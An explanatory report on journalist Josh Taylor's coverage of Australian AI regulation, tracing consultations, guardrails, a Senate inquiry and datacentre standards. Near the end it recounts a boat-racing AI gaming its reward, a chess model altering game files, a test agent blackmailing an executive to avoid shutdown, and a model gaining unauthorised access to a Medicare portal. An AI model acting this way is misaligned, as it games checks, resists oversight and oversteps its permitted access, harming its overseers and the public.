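# Josh Taylor's reporting on Australian AI regulation for Guardian Australia

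## Who Josh Taylor is and how he reports on AI

Josh Taylor is an Australian journalist who covers technology for Guardian Australia, the Australian edition of the British newspaper the Guardian. He works in Melbourne. Much of his recent reporting is about artificial intelligence (AI), including the Australian government's efforts to regulate it.

Those efforts have changed direction more than once. The federal government opened its first consultation on AI rules in 2023. In September 2024 it proposed "mandatory guardrails", ten legal duties for companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI, meaning AI that could seriously harm people or society. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. In July 2026 the prime minister announced national standards that would require the large datacentres behind AI to underwrite their power supply. Over the same years Taylor also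 wrote about the harms that people blame on AI and the dispute over whether developers may train their systems on copyrighted work.

### Career and beat

On the social network Bluesky, Taylor lists his subjects as technology, information security, freedom of information, politics and media. Freedom of information is a reporting method as well as a subject, because anyone may make a legal request for unpublished government documents. Reporters who do this often get stories that press offices would not offer them.

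Taylor started in the trade press. The technology writer Stilgherrian, in *ZDNet Australia is no more*, names him among the many journalists who worked in the Australian office of ZDNet, a technology news site. He then moved to Crikey, a politics and media site, which boasted in one item of having lured him away from writing about tech. The move probably happened around 2015, because the same item mentions Twitter hiring an editor for its new "Moments" feature, which launched in October that year.

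His record at the Australian IT Journalism Awards, known as the Lizzies, gives some idea of his specialities. According to the Australian IT Journalism Awards' *Past Winners & Livestream* list, he won Best Journalist in 2014, along with the prizes for telecommunications and for columns. He won again for consumer technology in 2021, for news in 2022, and for both news and telecommunications in 2023. The Lizzies have no category for AI. In 2026 Guardian Australia took two awards, and Influencing's *Top Tech Journalists Honoured at the 2026 Samsung IT Journalism Awards* (2026) credits work by Taylor and his colleague Sarah Martin among the winning entries. (Influencing, the host of the awards, describes one of the two as a prize for consumer technology coverage. The awards' own list has it as news coverage.)

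*Josh Taylor*, a machine-compiled profile on the site journalist.net, gives a rough picture of how he divides his time. It is a weak source, because it places him in the United Kingdom and a software-generated list can attach the wrong name to a story. About eight of the stories it lists for July and August 2026 concern AI or the datacentres that run it. At least as many concern the July failure of the mobile network run by Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company. Others deal with smartglasses and privacy, or with the use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around age checks on pornography sites. One is about a replica gun that the director of the FBI gave to an Australian police chief.

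Specialist AI reporting is new in Australia. The national broadcaster, the ABC, hired Cam Wilson as its AI reporter in May 2026. Wilson said it was, to his knowledge, the country's only reporting role devoted solely to AI, according to Mediaweek's *ABC appoints Crikey's Cam Wilson as national AI tech reporter* (2026). Taylor, by contrast, comes to AI as a reporter who already covers the privacy commissioner, the online safety regulator and the communications minister. That probably helps explain why so many of his AI stories focus on which existing authority is responsible for a product.

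### The institutions behind the stories

Australia is a federation in which the federal government in Canberra makes national law, while six states run most everyday services and decide most land use. A state can therefore try to attract an AI company, and approve its buildings, while federal ministers are still arguing over national rules. New South Wales (NSW), whose capital is Sydney, is the largest state by population.

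Federal ministers sit in parliament and answer there for their departments. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources leads on AI, and its minister in late 2025 was Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation. His job included both setting policy and attracting investment, and the two could be hard to separate. In a joint statement with the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, he presented the National AI Plan as the kind of policy clarity that attracts private investment, and welcomed a new partnership involving OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Other ministers handle related areas. The attorney general, for example, is responsible for copyright and privacy law.

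Before proposing a law, a department often publishes a non-binding consultation paper that sets out a problem and some options and invites anyone to reply in writing by a deadline. Companies can also reach ministers privately. In Treasury's *Meeting Brief* (2025), written for Chalmers before he met OpenAI on 18 September 2025, officials suggested that he invite the company's views on the National AI Plan, which was still in preparation. They also noted that OpenAI staff had met Treasury in June and stressed the importance of datacentres and better planning approvals. The public submissions did not reveal the meeting, but Treasury later released the brief under freedom of information law, with the names of the OpenAI people removed.

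The Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, can appoint a select committee to examine one subject. The committee gathers written submissions, questions witnesses in public, and ceases to exist once it has reported. The government can ignore its recommendations. One such committee studied AI from March to November 2024. State parliaments hold inquiries too, and *The NSW Legislative Council's inquiry into data centres* (Kwak, Nicotra and Leung, 2026) describes the NSW upper house's investigation of datacentres as the first of its kind in Australia.

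The eSafety commissioner is a regulator and, unlike a committee, can order the removal of harmful online material and enforce industry codes. The commissioner's authority covers online services and what people do with them, but not AI in general. It extends to an AI tool when, for example, someone uses the tool to make a sexual image of a real person and posts the image.

### The NSW government's emails about OpenAI

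OpenAI opened its first Australian office in Sydney in December 2025, at an event where the NSW treasurer and the chief executive of the design company Canva both spoke, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company’s ‘code red’ call*. Around the same time, the NSW Government praised a proposed $7 billion datacentre in the city's west and the state's standing as a technology hub in its release *Minns Labor Government welcomes OpenAI’s investment to NSW*. OpenAI's partner in the project was NEXTDC, an Australian datacentre operator. OpenAI's commitment was looser than the $7 billion figure might lead readers to think. In their announcement, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released among its papers, the two companies described a memorandum of understanding under which OpenAI "intends to be an initial offtaker", or early customer for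 the computing capacity, with an option to take more.

In July 2026 the Guardian ran a story based mainly on internal NSW government emails. Its headline described the government as "absolutely thrilled" to welcome OpenAI until someone mentioned the Terminator films. The *Josh Taylor* profile attributes the story to Taylor and summarises it. Staff were enthusiastic about OpenAI's new office, then joked about Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in those films, and the government toned down its public statements. The emails also showed how hard the state had worked to attract OpenAI, with a pitch based on Sydney's technology industry and datacentres.

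The second half of the story moved from the emails to the datacentres themselves, which keep backup generators in case the power fails. According to modelling cited in the story, the generators could cause significant pollution if they all ran at once. Industry representatives replied that this was unlikely. Greens members of the NSW parliament argued that current assessments understate the risk, and that the electricity grid may become less stable as datacentres draw more power from it. Generators at separate sites would normally run at different times, so it would take a widespread power failure to start them all together. If the Greens are right about the grid, growth in the industry would make such a failure more likely and increase the number of generators running during it.

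The summary on journalist.net gives no origin for the emails Taylor obtained, so "internal emails" is the safe description. He may have made a freedom of information request, given his interests, and the same profile mentions freedom of information laws in its entry on the replica gun. Someone may also have leaked the emails, or the NSW upper house may have ordered the government to hand them over. That power, which NSW Parliament's *About Orders for Papers* traces to the common law, covers documents from ministers' offices. Two federal departments have also released papers on OpenAI, but nothing connects these to the state emails in the Guardian. The Department of Finance released a ministerial briefing on the company under the Freedom of Information Act 1982, and the industry department's release includes an OpenAI email of August 2025 about a welcoming quote from the NSW innovation minister.

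The state's correspondence with AI companies led to at least one other story besides Taylor's. *AI giant Anthropic wanted massive data centre capacity in NSW*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, concerns emails about another American developer, Anthropic, that were discussed on the ABC. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been interested in up to 5 gigawatts of datacentre capacity in NSW, three times Australia's total capacity at the time.

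Taylor's story showed something the December release had left out, that officials saw how a warm welcome to an AI company might sound to the public and adjusted the wording. The emails also show the state courting OpenAI, whereas the release presented it as simply receiving good news. The joke matters least, since people joke at work. The emails are much weaker evidence about regulation. They show enthusiasm, but the summary mentions no rule that NSW relaxed for OpenAI and no concession it offered.

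### Atlassian's limits on staff AI spending

Later that month the Guardian reported that Atlassian, the Australian company whose software many office teams use to track their work, was monitoring its staff's spending on AI more closely. The rules were the company's own, and no regulator appears to have been involved. The story shows that Taylor's beat includes what happens inside companies as well as inside government, which the OpenAI story covered. The attribution to Taylor again rests on the journalist.net profile. Trade outlets that picked up the story credit the Guardian.

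AI developers charge business users by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long. HCAMag's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees* repeats the prices that the Guardian gave for a million input tokens: US$5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and US$10 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. HCAMag, a magazine for personnel managers, puts a paragraph at around 100 tokens, so even at the higher price, US$10 pays for a model to read about ten thousand paragraphs. But agents, programs that work through a long task with little supervision, may read the same files again at every step. The Next Web's *Atlassian puts its engineers on an AI budget* explains how an agent left to run on its own can build up a large bill. Some firms had made this worse by treating heavy use as a sign of productivity, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon closed an internal leaderboard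 of AI use after employees began wasting tokens to raise their rank.

Atlassian responded by giving each employee a budget. People Matters, another personnel publication, reports that employees lose access when the money runs out and regain it in the next cycle, though they can ask for more. In a statement to the Guardian, which People Matters also carries, an Atlassian spokesperson called the budgets "significant" and said that the company set them by role, according to how different teams work. The company presented itself as generous, which is compatible with the Guardian's headline about it tightening its tracking of staff.

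The Guardian can most safely be credited with reporting a local case for Australian readers and getting the company's reply on the record, because the wider story was already out. By the start of July, 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* had used leaked chats, emails and screenshots from Atlassian, Amazon, Adobe and others to describe firms trying to hold down their AI costs.

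### Reporting and opinion

Neither story contains much that could count as Taylor's own opinion, which is normal for news. A news report can show what he thought worth pursuing and whom he chose to call, but the claims in it belong to the people who made them. The warning in one of his July headlines that AI models are "already doing things their creators never intended" came from the assistant technology minister. In another story, the writer Cory Doctorow predicts that the AI investment bubble will burst, and advises governments to wait and then put the leftover hardware to public use. Headline wording is also poor evidence of Taylor's views, because editors write the headlines at most newspapers.

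A reader can learn even less from live blogs, which are rolling pages of short updates on the day's events. They make up more than a dozen of the July and August entries on journalist.net. One from August covers both South Australia's agreement with OpenAI and a near-miss between two airliners at Sydney airport. Reporters commonly take turns on a live blog through the day, so a name at the top does not establish who wrote a given item, let alone what that person thinks of it.

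Analysis comes closer to a personal view. After the Telstra failure, for example, the Guardian published a piece calling it "a stark reminder" of what happens when one system fails. Taylor's opinions are most likely to appear in articles of that kind and in any columns. He won a prize for his columns, but that was in 2014, nine years before the first federal consultation on AI rules.

Readers can also credit Taylor with the wrong views by confusing him with a colleague. Josh Butler, Kelly Burke and Tom McIlroy have all written about AI policy too. Butler joined Guardian Australia's political team at the end of 2021, according to Ahmed (2021) in *The Guardian taps Butler on the political team*. Mediaweek's *Guardian Australia strengthens editorial team with key appointments* describes McIlroy as the chief political correspondent in Canberra.

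## The first consultation, the mandatory guardrails and the Senate inquiry, 2023–2024

The government opened its first consultation on AI rules on 1 June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ed Husic, then Labor's industry and science minister, published two papers that day. According to Husic's release, *Safe and responsible AI* reviewed existing rules in Australia and overseas, and the gaps in them. The other paper dealt with generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request.

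Many existing laws already applied to AI. Discrimination law covered employers whether a manager or a computer program sorted job applications, and privacy and consumer law applied to AI companies too. The government wanted to know what those laws did not cover. According to the law firm MinterEllison's *An AI balancing act*, it wanted any new rules to provide safeguards, especially for high-risk AI, and enough certainty for businesses to invest.

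The Guardian covered the paper in a news story and in an explainer by Taylor. The news story was about a possible ban on some high-risk uses of AI, including deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered by AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. IAPP's *Australia considers high risk AI prohibition* summarises the news story without naming its author.

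Taylor's explainer does not mention that leading researchers and executives had just signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. The warning dominated AI news that week, and the host began with it in Husic's *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*. Leaving it out kept the explainer close to the discussion paper, which was mostly about ordinary uses of AI, but Taylor's readers did not learn why the minister was being asked about extinction on breakfast television.

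Taylor's more original reporting came in August, when he drew on the public submissions to the consultation to report that Google had asked the government for copyright rules that would let AI developers train on published work unless the owner opted out. He put this to two academics. Kayleen Manwaring, a law lecturer at the University of New South Wales, said that copyright normally requires the copier to ask first. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that the proposal would put the burden on the people who made the work.

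In September, Le Meur (2023) sent the story to a mailing list for people developing a technical standard to let websites opt out of text and data mining, and complained that Google had still not acted.

### The interim response of January 2024

Husic published the government's interim response on 17 January 2024. The government planned to regulate AI according to risk. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic said it would concentrate on high-risk settings and that low-risk uses would continue largely as before. *Mandatory safety guardrails foreshadowed for high-risk AI* (Mellis and Gordon, 2024) lists critical infrastructure, medical devices and biometric identification among the high-risk settings. Low-risk uses included email filters.

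Little of this was binding yet. The government promised an expert group, a voluntary safety standard, and talks with industry about labelling AI-generated content. Mandatory testing before release was only "on the table", according to the Guardian's *Australia May Require Tech Companies to Label AI-Generated Content Like ChatGPT* (2024). The same story mentions a survey in which only a third of Australians thought existing safeguards were adequate, and names software that assesses job applications as a candidate for stricter rules. In Brookes's *‘Light on and late’*, experts complained about the pace, and Husic declared self-regulation of risky technologies over but would not say when the new rules would arrive.

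A second Guardian story, *Australian creatives and publishers could be paid* (2024), covered jobs and copyright. Husic warned that AI could do to office work what automation had done to factories, and did not rule out making AI companies pay for the material they train on. David Coleman, the shadow communications minister, called the response "thin" and said it mainly created another committee.

Taylor's known coverage of this period is limited. Copies of these two stories circulating online don't name an author, and no other story about the interim response is known to be his. A 2023 Guardian story, "Australia 'at the back of the pack' in regulating AI, experts warn", may also be his, but its byline has not been established, so this report credits it to the paper.

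### Ten duties for high-risk AI

In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. Its main argument was that AI needed rules that applied before harm occurred. Most Australian law deals with harm afterwards, and few rules covered how companies build AI, although such rules exist for gene technology and nuclear technology. Developers can test a system for faults before it hurts anyone, while the people it affects can rarely see those faults.

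In plain words, an organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish who is responsible for its AI and how it will comply with the rules;
2. identify the risks of each system and reduce them;
3. secure the system, and check the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that a person can oversee it and step in;
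6. tell people when AI makes a decision about them, talks to them or produces what they are looking at;
7. give the people it affects a way to challenge its use or its results;
8. share information about data, models and faults with the other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. assess whether the system meets the other duties, and certify that it does.

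Whether a system counted as high-risk would depend on its use. The department proposed to weigh the possible harm to a person's human rights, physical or mental health, and legal position or something of similar importance, such as access to work. It would also weigh harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. Finally, it would consider how severe and widespread the harm would be. This approach can cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, but a small company has to make a legal judgement before it knows whether the rules apply.

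General-purpose AI did not fit this test. These models have many uses, including some their developers did not plan for, so a developer cannot list and weigh each one. The department therefore treated them as a separate category of high-risk AI, and asked whether the guardrails should apply to all of them or only to those above some threshold, such as a set amount of computation used in training. A broad rule would cover modest models that pose little danger, while a threshold based on computation could miss a small model adapted for a dangerous purpose.

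### A rejected job applicant

A hypothetical hiring tool shows how the duties would have worked. A software company sells a program that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill 500 positions. The program learned from records of past hires, most of whom had never taken a long break from work. It gives a low score to a woman who spent three years caring for a child, and the supermarket rejects her.

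The program would very likely be high-risk. It affects her access to work and may discriminate against her because of her sex or family responsibilities, and the same is true for everyone with a similar history.

As the developer, the software company would have to examine where the hiring records came from and whom they left out before selling the program, and test whether it marks down equally qualified people with career gaps. It would also have to give recruiters a way to override a score, and certify that the program meets the guardrails. It would then have to tell the supermarket what the tests found, so that the supermarket knows before using the program if it is unreliable for people returning to work.

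As the deployer, the supermarket knows things that the developer does not, such as what the jobs involve and who applies for them, so it would have to assess the risks again for its own use. It would have to tell applicants that AI plays a part in the decision, put in charge a recruiter who can overrule the ranking, and monitor the results. The rejected woman could then challenge the decision. If a recruiter reviewed her application and found that the career break explained the score, the supermarket would have to correct its process and report the problem to the developer, whose other customers may be rejecting people for the same reason.

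None of this would guarantee her a job or compensation. She would probably still need discrimination law to get either, although the records kept under the guardrails could help her with a case that is now very hard to prove.

### Three ways to make the duties law

The department offered three legal routes. The first was to write the guardrails into existing regulations, sector by sector. Regulators who know their industries would be in charge, but rules for a hiring tool, for example, might take years to arrive. The second was a framework law that would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, with amendments to existing laws so that current regulators could enforce them. Everyone would have the same definitions, though those regulators could still act only within their powers. The third was a new AI act covering the whole economy, similar to the European Union's. It could create an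 independent AI regulator, which would take money and time to set up.

Respondents agreed much more about having rules than about whether to put them in a separate AI act. Consultation ran for a month from 5 September, and by mid-October the government had published 275 submissions, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). Human rights groups, media companies and many universities wanted a separate act, while Atlassian and the four biggest banks did not.

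The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney was more concerned with enforcement. In its submission, HTI (2024) argued that the new law should build on existing laws and regulators, and discussed both enforcement by regulators and a new right to sue. If only a regulator can enforce the guardrails, the rejected applicant depends on it choosing to look into supermarkets.

Until parliament acted, companies had the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the government published on the same day. InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI* describes it as a stopgap, since no law could take effect before 2025. Nine of its ten guardrails match the mandatory proposals. The tenth replaces certification with consulting the people an organisation's AI affects. Read, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible use of AI*, advised businesses to start following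 the standard in preparation for the law. The government's National AI Centre found that nearly 80 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI responsibly, but under a third were following the recommended practices.

The opposition objected to another consultation. Coleman and his colleague Paul Fletcher said the government should "start making decisions", Information Age reported in *Australian govt proposes EU style AI regulations*.

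The Guardian's report on the proposals, *Labor Considers an Artificial Intelligence Act to Impose 'Mandatory Guardrails'* (2024), also circulates without a byline, so it cannot safely be credited to Taylor. It explains the possible AI act well and describes seven of the ten guardrails, omitting the duties to assign responsibility, to check data and to share information along the supply chain. Under the last two, the supermarket would have been warned about its hiring tool.

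### The Senate inquiry

While the department was drafting the guardrails, the Senate's select committee on AI, chaired by Labor's Tony Sheldon, held its own inquiry. According to the Copyright Agency's *Senate Committee AI inquiry announced* (2024), the inquiry's remit included recent trends (especially in generative AI), bias and error, other countries' approaches, possible benefits, elections and the environment.

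Some of the most concrete evidence came from people whose work AI had copied. Dudley-Nicholson's *Calls for law as AI rogues plunder Australian creatives* reports that a voice actor lost a contract and was replaced by a copy of his own voice. Another actor's digital voice appeared in a pornographic advertisement without her consent. By contrast, the Australian Information Industry Association, a trade group, warned that talk of risk was keeping companies from using AI while other countries invested, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told*. Good Ancestors, a policy charity, was more concerned about the most advanced systems. In *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI*, it proposed an AI safety institute to test them, along with safety screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

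Regan (2024) reports in *Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to front Senate AI inquiry* that the committee called the four companies to its fifth hearing, on 16 August. The Labor senator Varun Ghosh asked Amazon what happened to questions that people put to Alexa, its voice assistant. Pash (2024) explains in *Alexa* that the device listens continuously for its wake word, then turns the question that follows into text. Amazon's executives could not say how many recordings the company stored and used to train AI. Google would not say clearly which of its users' data went into training, and Sheldon later criticised both companies for this.

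Melinda Claybaugh, global privacy policy director at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave evidence on 11 September. She first denied that the company had used Australians' posts going back to 2007. The Greens senator David Shoebridge then said that Meta had taken every public photo and text since that year unless the user had deliberately made it private. Fortune's *Meta admits in Australia hearing that it trains AI on user data* (2024) reports that she replied, "Correct." Claybaugh said that Meta did not use the accounts of people under 18, but could not say what happened to old posts by adults who had joined as children.

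Australians could not opt out of having their posts used to train Meta's AI, although Europeans could. InnovationAus' *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI* reports Meta's explanation that no Australian law required it to offer the choice. This is a direct case for regulation, because Meta already had an opt-out and was withholding it where the law allowed.

Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI* notes that Meta had already disclosed in 2023 that it used public posts. The hearing established how far back the data went and how little control Australians had over it.

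Taylor's clearest contribution to coverage of the inquiry is his Guardian story on Meta's evidence, but it leaves out an exchange about children. YourLifeChoices' *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user’s public data* reports that Sheldon asked whether Meta would collect photos of his own children from his public account, and that Claybaugh acknowledged it would. Without that exchange, a reader could take the exclusion of under-18s' accounts to mean that Meta did not collect children's pictures.

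### Thirteen recommendations and the objections

In its final report in November 2024, the Australian Senate (2024) committee made 13 recommendations, three of them about the proposed law. It backed the department's most ambitious option, a new AI act for the whole economy. It also wanted a list of high-risk uses to supplement the general test, as iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reports, and wanted the list to name general-purpose models. A list would have removed most of the doubt about whether the guardrails applied to the hiring tool.

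In three recommendations on work, the committee asked the government to treat AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, extend workplace safety law to the dangers of AI, and consult workers and employers on further rules. Another three called for more consultation with creative workers, for developers to disclose and pay for the copyrighted work they train on, and for a way to pay creators when companies sell AI output based on their work.

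Two more recommendations dealt with automated decisions. One would give people a right to ask how an important automated decision about them was made. The other would create consistent rules for automated decisions by government. The royal commission into robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, had urged such rules. The remaining two recommendations were to increase support for Australia's own AI industry and to take a national approach to the growth of datacentres. The 13 recommendations did not include the safety institute that Good Ancestors had proposed.

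The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they called AI governance "one of the 21st century's greatest public policy challenges" and wanted protection for cybersecurity, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions. But they opposed rules that would cost Australia jobs or productivity, and they rejected the idea that AI affecting people at work should automatically count as high-risk. They were right that this category is broad, since a program that schedules shifts affects workers' rights but may do far less damage than one that decides whom to hire. The majority would answer that workers seldom get to choose the software their employer uses. The dissent is also somewhat at odds with the Coalition's complaint two months earlier that Labor was too slow to decide.

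The Greens and David Pocock, an independent senator, wrote additional comments, which members use to add to a report without necessarily rejecting it. The Greens thought the majority was too cautious and wanted an overall strategy that would bring Australia into line with places such as Europe and California. Pocock had spent part of the year campaigning for limits on political deepfakes before the 2025 election. To make the point, he published AI-made videos of the prime minister and the opposition leader announcing a ban on gambling advertising.

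Kelly Burke, not Taylor, wrote the Guardian's main story on the final report. She led with Sheldon's accusation that Amazon, Google and Meta were pillaging Australian culture and data, and devoted much of the article to creative workers. The Australian Government (2026) did not formally respond to the committee until April 2026, four months after dropping the mandatory guardrails.

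## From dropped guardrails to a planned AI regulator, 2025–2026

On 2 December 2025 the government published the National AI Plan and dropped the mandatory guardrails. MLex (2025) summarised the new policy as a "light-touch approach". Companies would follow existing laws, and each regulator would deal with AI in its own field. A new AI Safety Institute would test advanced models and advise the regulators.

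*Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the Australian Government's plan, does not mention the guardrails or explain why ministers gave them up. Much of its case for relying on existing regulators and laws instead is about flexibility. These regulators know their industries, and most Australian law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies to an act whatever tool someone uses to commit it. Where the law doesn't cover a specific harm, parliament can pass a narrow law against it, as it did for sexual deepfakes. The government could also point to a Treasury review, which found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as well as it protects buyers of other products, and identified only minor points to clarify.

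The other argument was economic. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, linked AI adoption to investment, productivity and higher living standards. Businesses that are unsure about their legal liability tend to put off using AI, and the government's remedy was to explain the laws they already had to follow. That would give them less to learn than a new act, but an act listing high-risk uses, which the Senate committee had wanted, might have settled the same doubts.

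Neither argument addresses the industry department's 2024 point that most Australian law deals with harm after it occurs. The AI Safety Institute partly addressed it. Under the plan, the institute would cover "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the system. But it could not order a company to do anything. If it found a dangerous fault in a model, it would have to persuade a regulator to act, and that regulator would need a law that covered the problem.

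### Walsh's criticism and the reply to the Senate

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, had been one of 12 experts on the government's temporary advisory group. In a speech at the National Press Club in Canberra, reported by Information Age, he said ministers had ignored "almost all" of his advice, including to pass dedicated AI laws. He asked what made Australia "so special" that it could have the benefits of AI without the laws other countries were introducing.

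Walsh gave deepfake nudes as his example of a harm that needed a new law. It is not his best example, because ministers could reply that they were proposing exactly that kind of narrow law against a specific harm. His broader complaint is harder to answer, because such laws are usually passed after people have already been harmed. Walsh welcomed the AI Safety Institute but also wanted independent advice. The government had planned a permanent advisory board and spent $188,000 choosing 12 nominees from 275 applicants, then quietly scrapped the plan in August 2025.

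Others thought the plan did too little to build up Australian AI. One academy complained that the plan's only concrete actions on computing power were for datacentres, and asked for a ten-year strategy, in comments collected by Scimex, a science news service. Charlton argued against a hands-off approach the day before Walsh spoke, telling a conference of business economists that "lazy Liberal laissez-faire" would leave Australia renting other countries' technology.

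The Australian Government (2026) finally responded to the Senate inquiry on 1 April. It grouped the committee's 13 recommendations by theme and did not mark any as accepted or rejected. The only recommendations it said it had accepted were from the robodebt royal commission.

The government effectively rejected the committee's call for an AI act covering the whole economy, replying that existing laws would remain the foundation. The committee had the most success on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department was already drafting consistent rules for their use in government services, and ministers were considering a right to ask how such a decision was made. A change to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will also require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of important decisions they largely automate. The government offered voluntary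 principles for datacentres.

On work, the response promised more talks with unions and employers but did not commit to treating workplace AI as high-risk. It cited research by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which found that only 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation and expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away. This research is weak support for waiting, because the agency based its analysis on GPT-4, a model that OpenAI had released three years before the response.

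### Charlton's warning about unintended behaviour

In July 2026 Charlton gave a speech on AI safety in Sydney. The headline on Taylor's story quoted his warning that AI models were "already doing things their creators never intended". In the full text of the speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton gives this warning as part of his argument that governments should act while the behaviour is "still confined to the testing lab".

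He gave three examples. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points. The system learned to score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets than it could by finishing the race. More recently, researchers asked advanced models to beat a powerful chess program, and one losing model altered the files recording the pieces' positions. In the third, a developer put an AI agent in charge of a fictional company's email. The agent learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials.

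Charlton told his audience that the blackmail test was a deliberately engineered simulation and that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world. The examples are good evidence that a system can pursue a goal in ways its developer did not want, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

The headline quoted the most alarming part of the speech but left out the reference to the laboratory, so a reader could think the quotation described products already on sale. Much of the rest of the speech was a progress report on the AI Safety Institute and an argument that safety rules help innovation, because people will not use technology they distrust. The warning was more newsworthy than either, so it was reasonable to lead with it. It was also the part of the speech that fitted least well with the government's policy.

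In the same speech, Charlton defended that policy by saying that relying on existing regulators meant "faster rules", not fewer. But he also compared AI with aircraft, which cannot fly without a certificate of airworthiness, and said that unaligned AI (AI that does not reliably do what people intend) should not enter critical infrastructure. An aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft, but the AI Safety Institute had no such power over AI models. The government had also dropped the proposed duty to certify high-risk AI, which was the proposal most like an airworthiness certificate.

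Charlton said that the institute, headed by Kate Conroy, had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month and had signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts in May. It was also working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, to study what happens when many companies' AI agents interact. Each agent might behave properly while the group still produces a bad result. A second project, led by the national science agency CSIRO, looked at how people can check the work of very capable systems. Its first results were due later in the year.

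### The AI Standards and the datacentres

On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, moved the government some way back towards legislation with a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. He began with his student days there in the 1980s, when, he said, Australia declined to follow Thatcher's Britain and Reagan's America. He wanted a similarly independent course on AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes him warning against handing national sovereignty to "foreign monopolies", though he was still "serious about attracting frontier AI investment".

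The speech came with two announcements. An Office of AI opened that day in the prime minister's own department, and it would draft a set of national AI Standards. According to the accompanying release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, the law would require large datacentres to:

- underwrite the extra electricity supply they need;
- cover their share of grid connection costs in full;
- cut their consumption when the grid is under strain;
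- use water as efficiently as they can.

Underwriting a power supply means taking on the financial risk of building it, for example by committing to buy a new solar farm's output for many years. Without such a commitment, a datacentre can increase demand before supply grows, and households may pay more for power. The release also promised creators control over the use of their work in training AI.

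Three and a half months earlier, the government had still been offering voluntary principles for datacentres. Yet the July standards barely addressed how AI systems behave. A datacentre could meet all four duties while running the hiring tool that marks down applicants with career breaks. Albanese did not intend to cover everything, and in Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*, he says legislating "for every possible eventuality or risk" could lose Australia investment altogether.

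The duty to use less power may also lead datacentres to run their diesel generators more. An operator that has to cut its demand on the grid can pause some of its computing or switch to the backup generators that worried the NSW Greens. Many datacentres would receive the same request during a grid emergency, so the standards will need to specify whether switching to diesel counts as compliance.

The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, accused Albanese of wrapping AI in bureaucracy, according to the Augusta-Margaret River Times' *Australia's new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*. The Greens senator David Shoebridge feared Labor would put technology companies first and called for an independent AI regulator. Kuang, in *Australia is changing course on AI*, pointed out that crucial details were still missing. The law scholar Rita Matulionyte, writing for the ADM+S Centre, a research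 centre on automated decisions, called the standards a good starting point but wanted more on misinformation, deepfakes and unsafe health apps. She also doubted they would calm local fears about datacentres.

Josh Taylor followed up the speech with a story on calls for a moratorium on new datacentres, and he reported on a local dispute over one at Plumpton. The case for a moratorium depends partly on timing. The July release said the legislation was planned for early 2027, and ministers did not say whether the duties would apply to datacentres approved before then. A moratorium would stop developers from getting approval before the rules take effect. It would also delay projects that already meet the rules, in a country that had the world's second-highest capital investment in datacentres in 2024. The government chose to let construction continue. It promised communities a say in where large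 datacentres go, but also faster approvals.

A week after the speech, ministers published a list of AI safety priorities. Fraser (2026) lists them as a "digital duty of care" for online services, more privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as prices set through surveillance, and rules for automated decisions by government. He welcomed the renewed energy. Most of the priorities added to existing areas of law, so the December 2025 approach still applied to everything except datacentres and creative work.

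### The Medicare incident and the November plan

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, so when Charlton said in July that unintended behaviour was confined to the laboratory, he had no way of knowing that this was already out of date.

Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). It kept the full report secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. No known story by Taylor covers the announcement.

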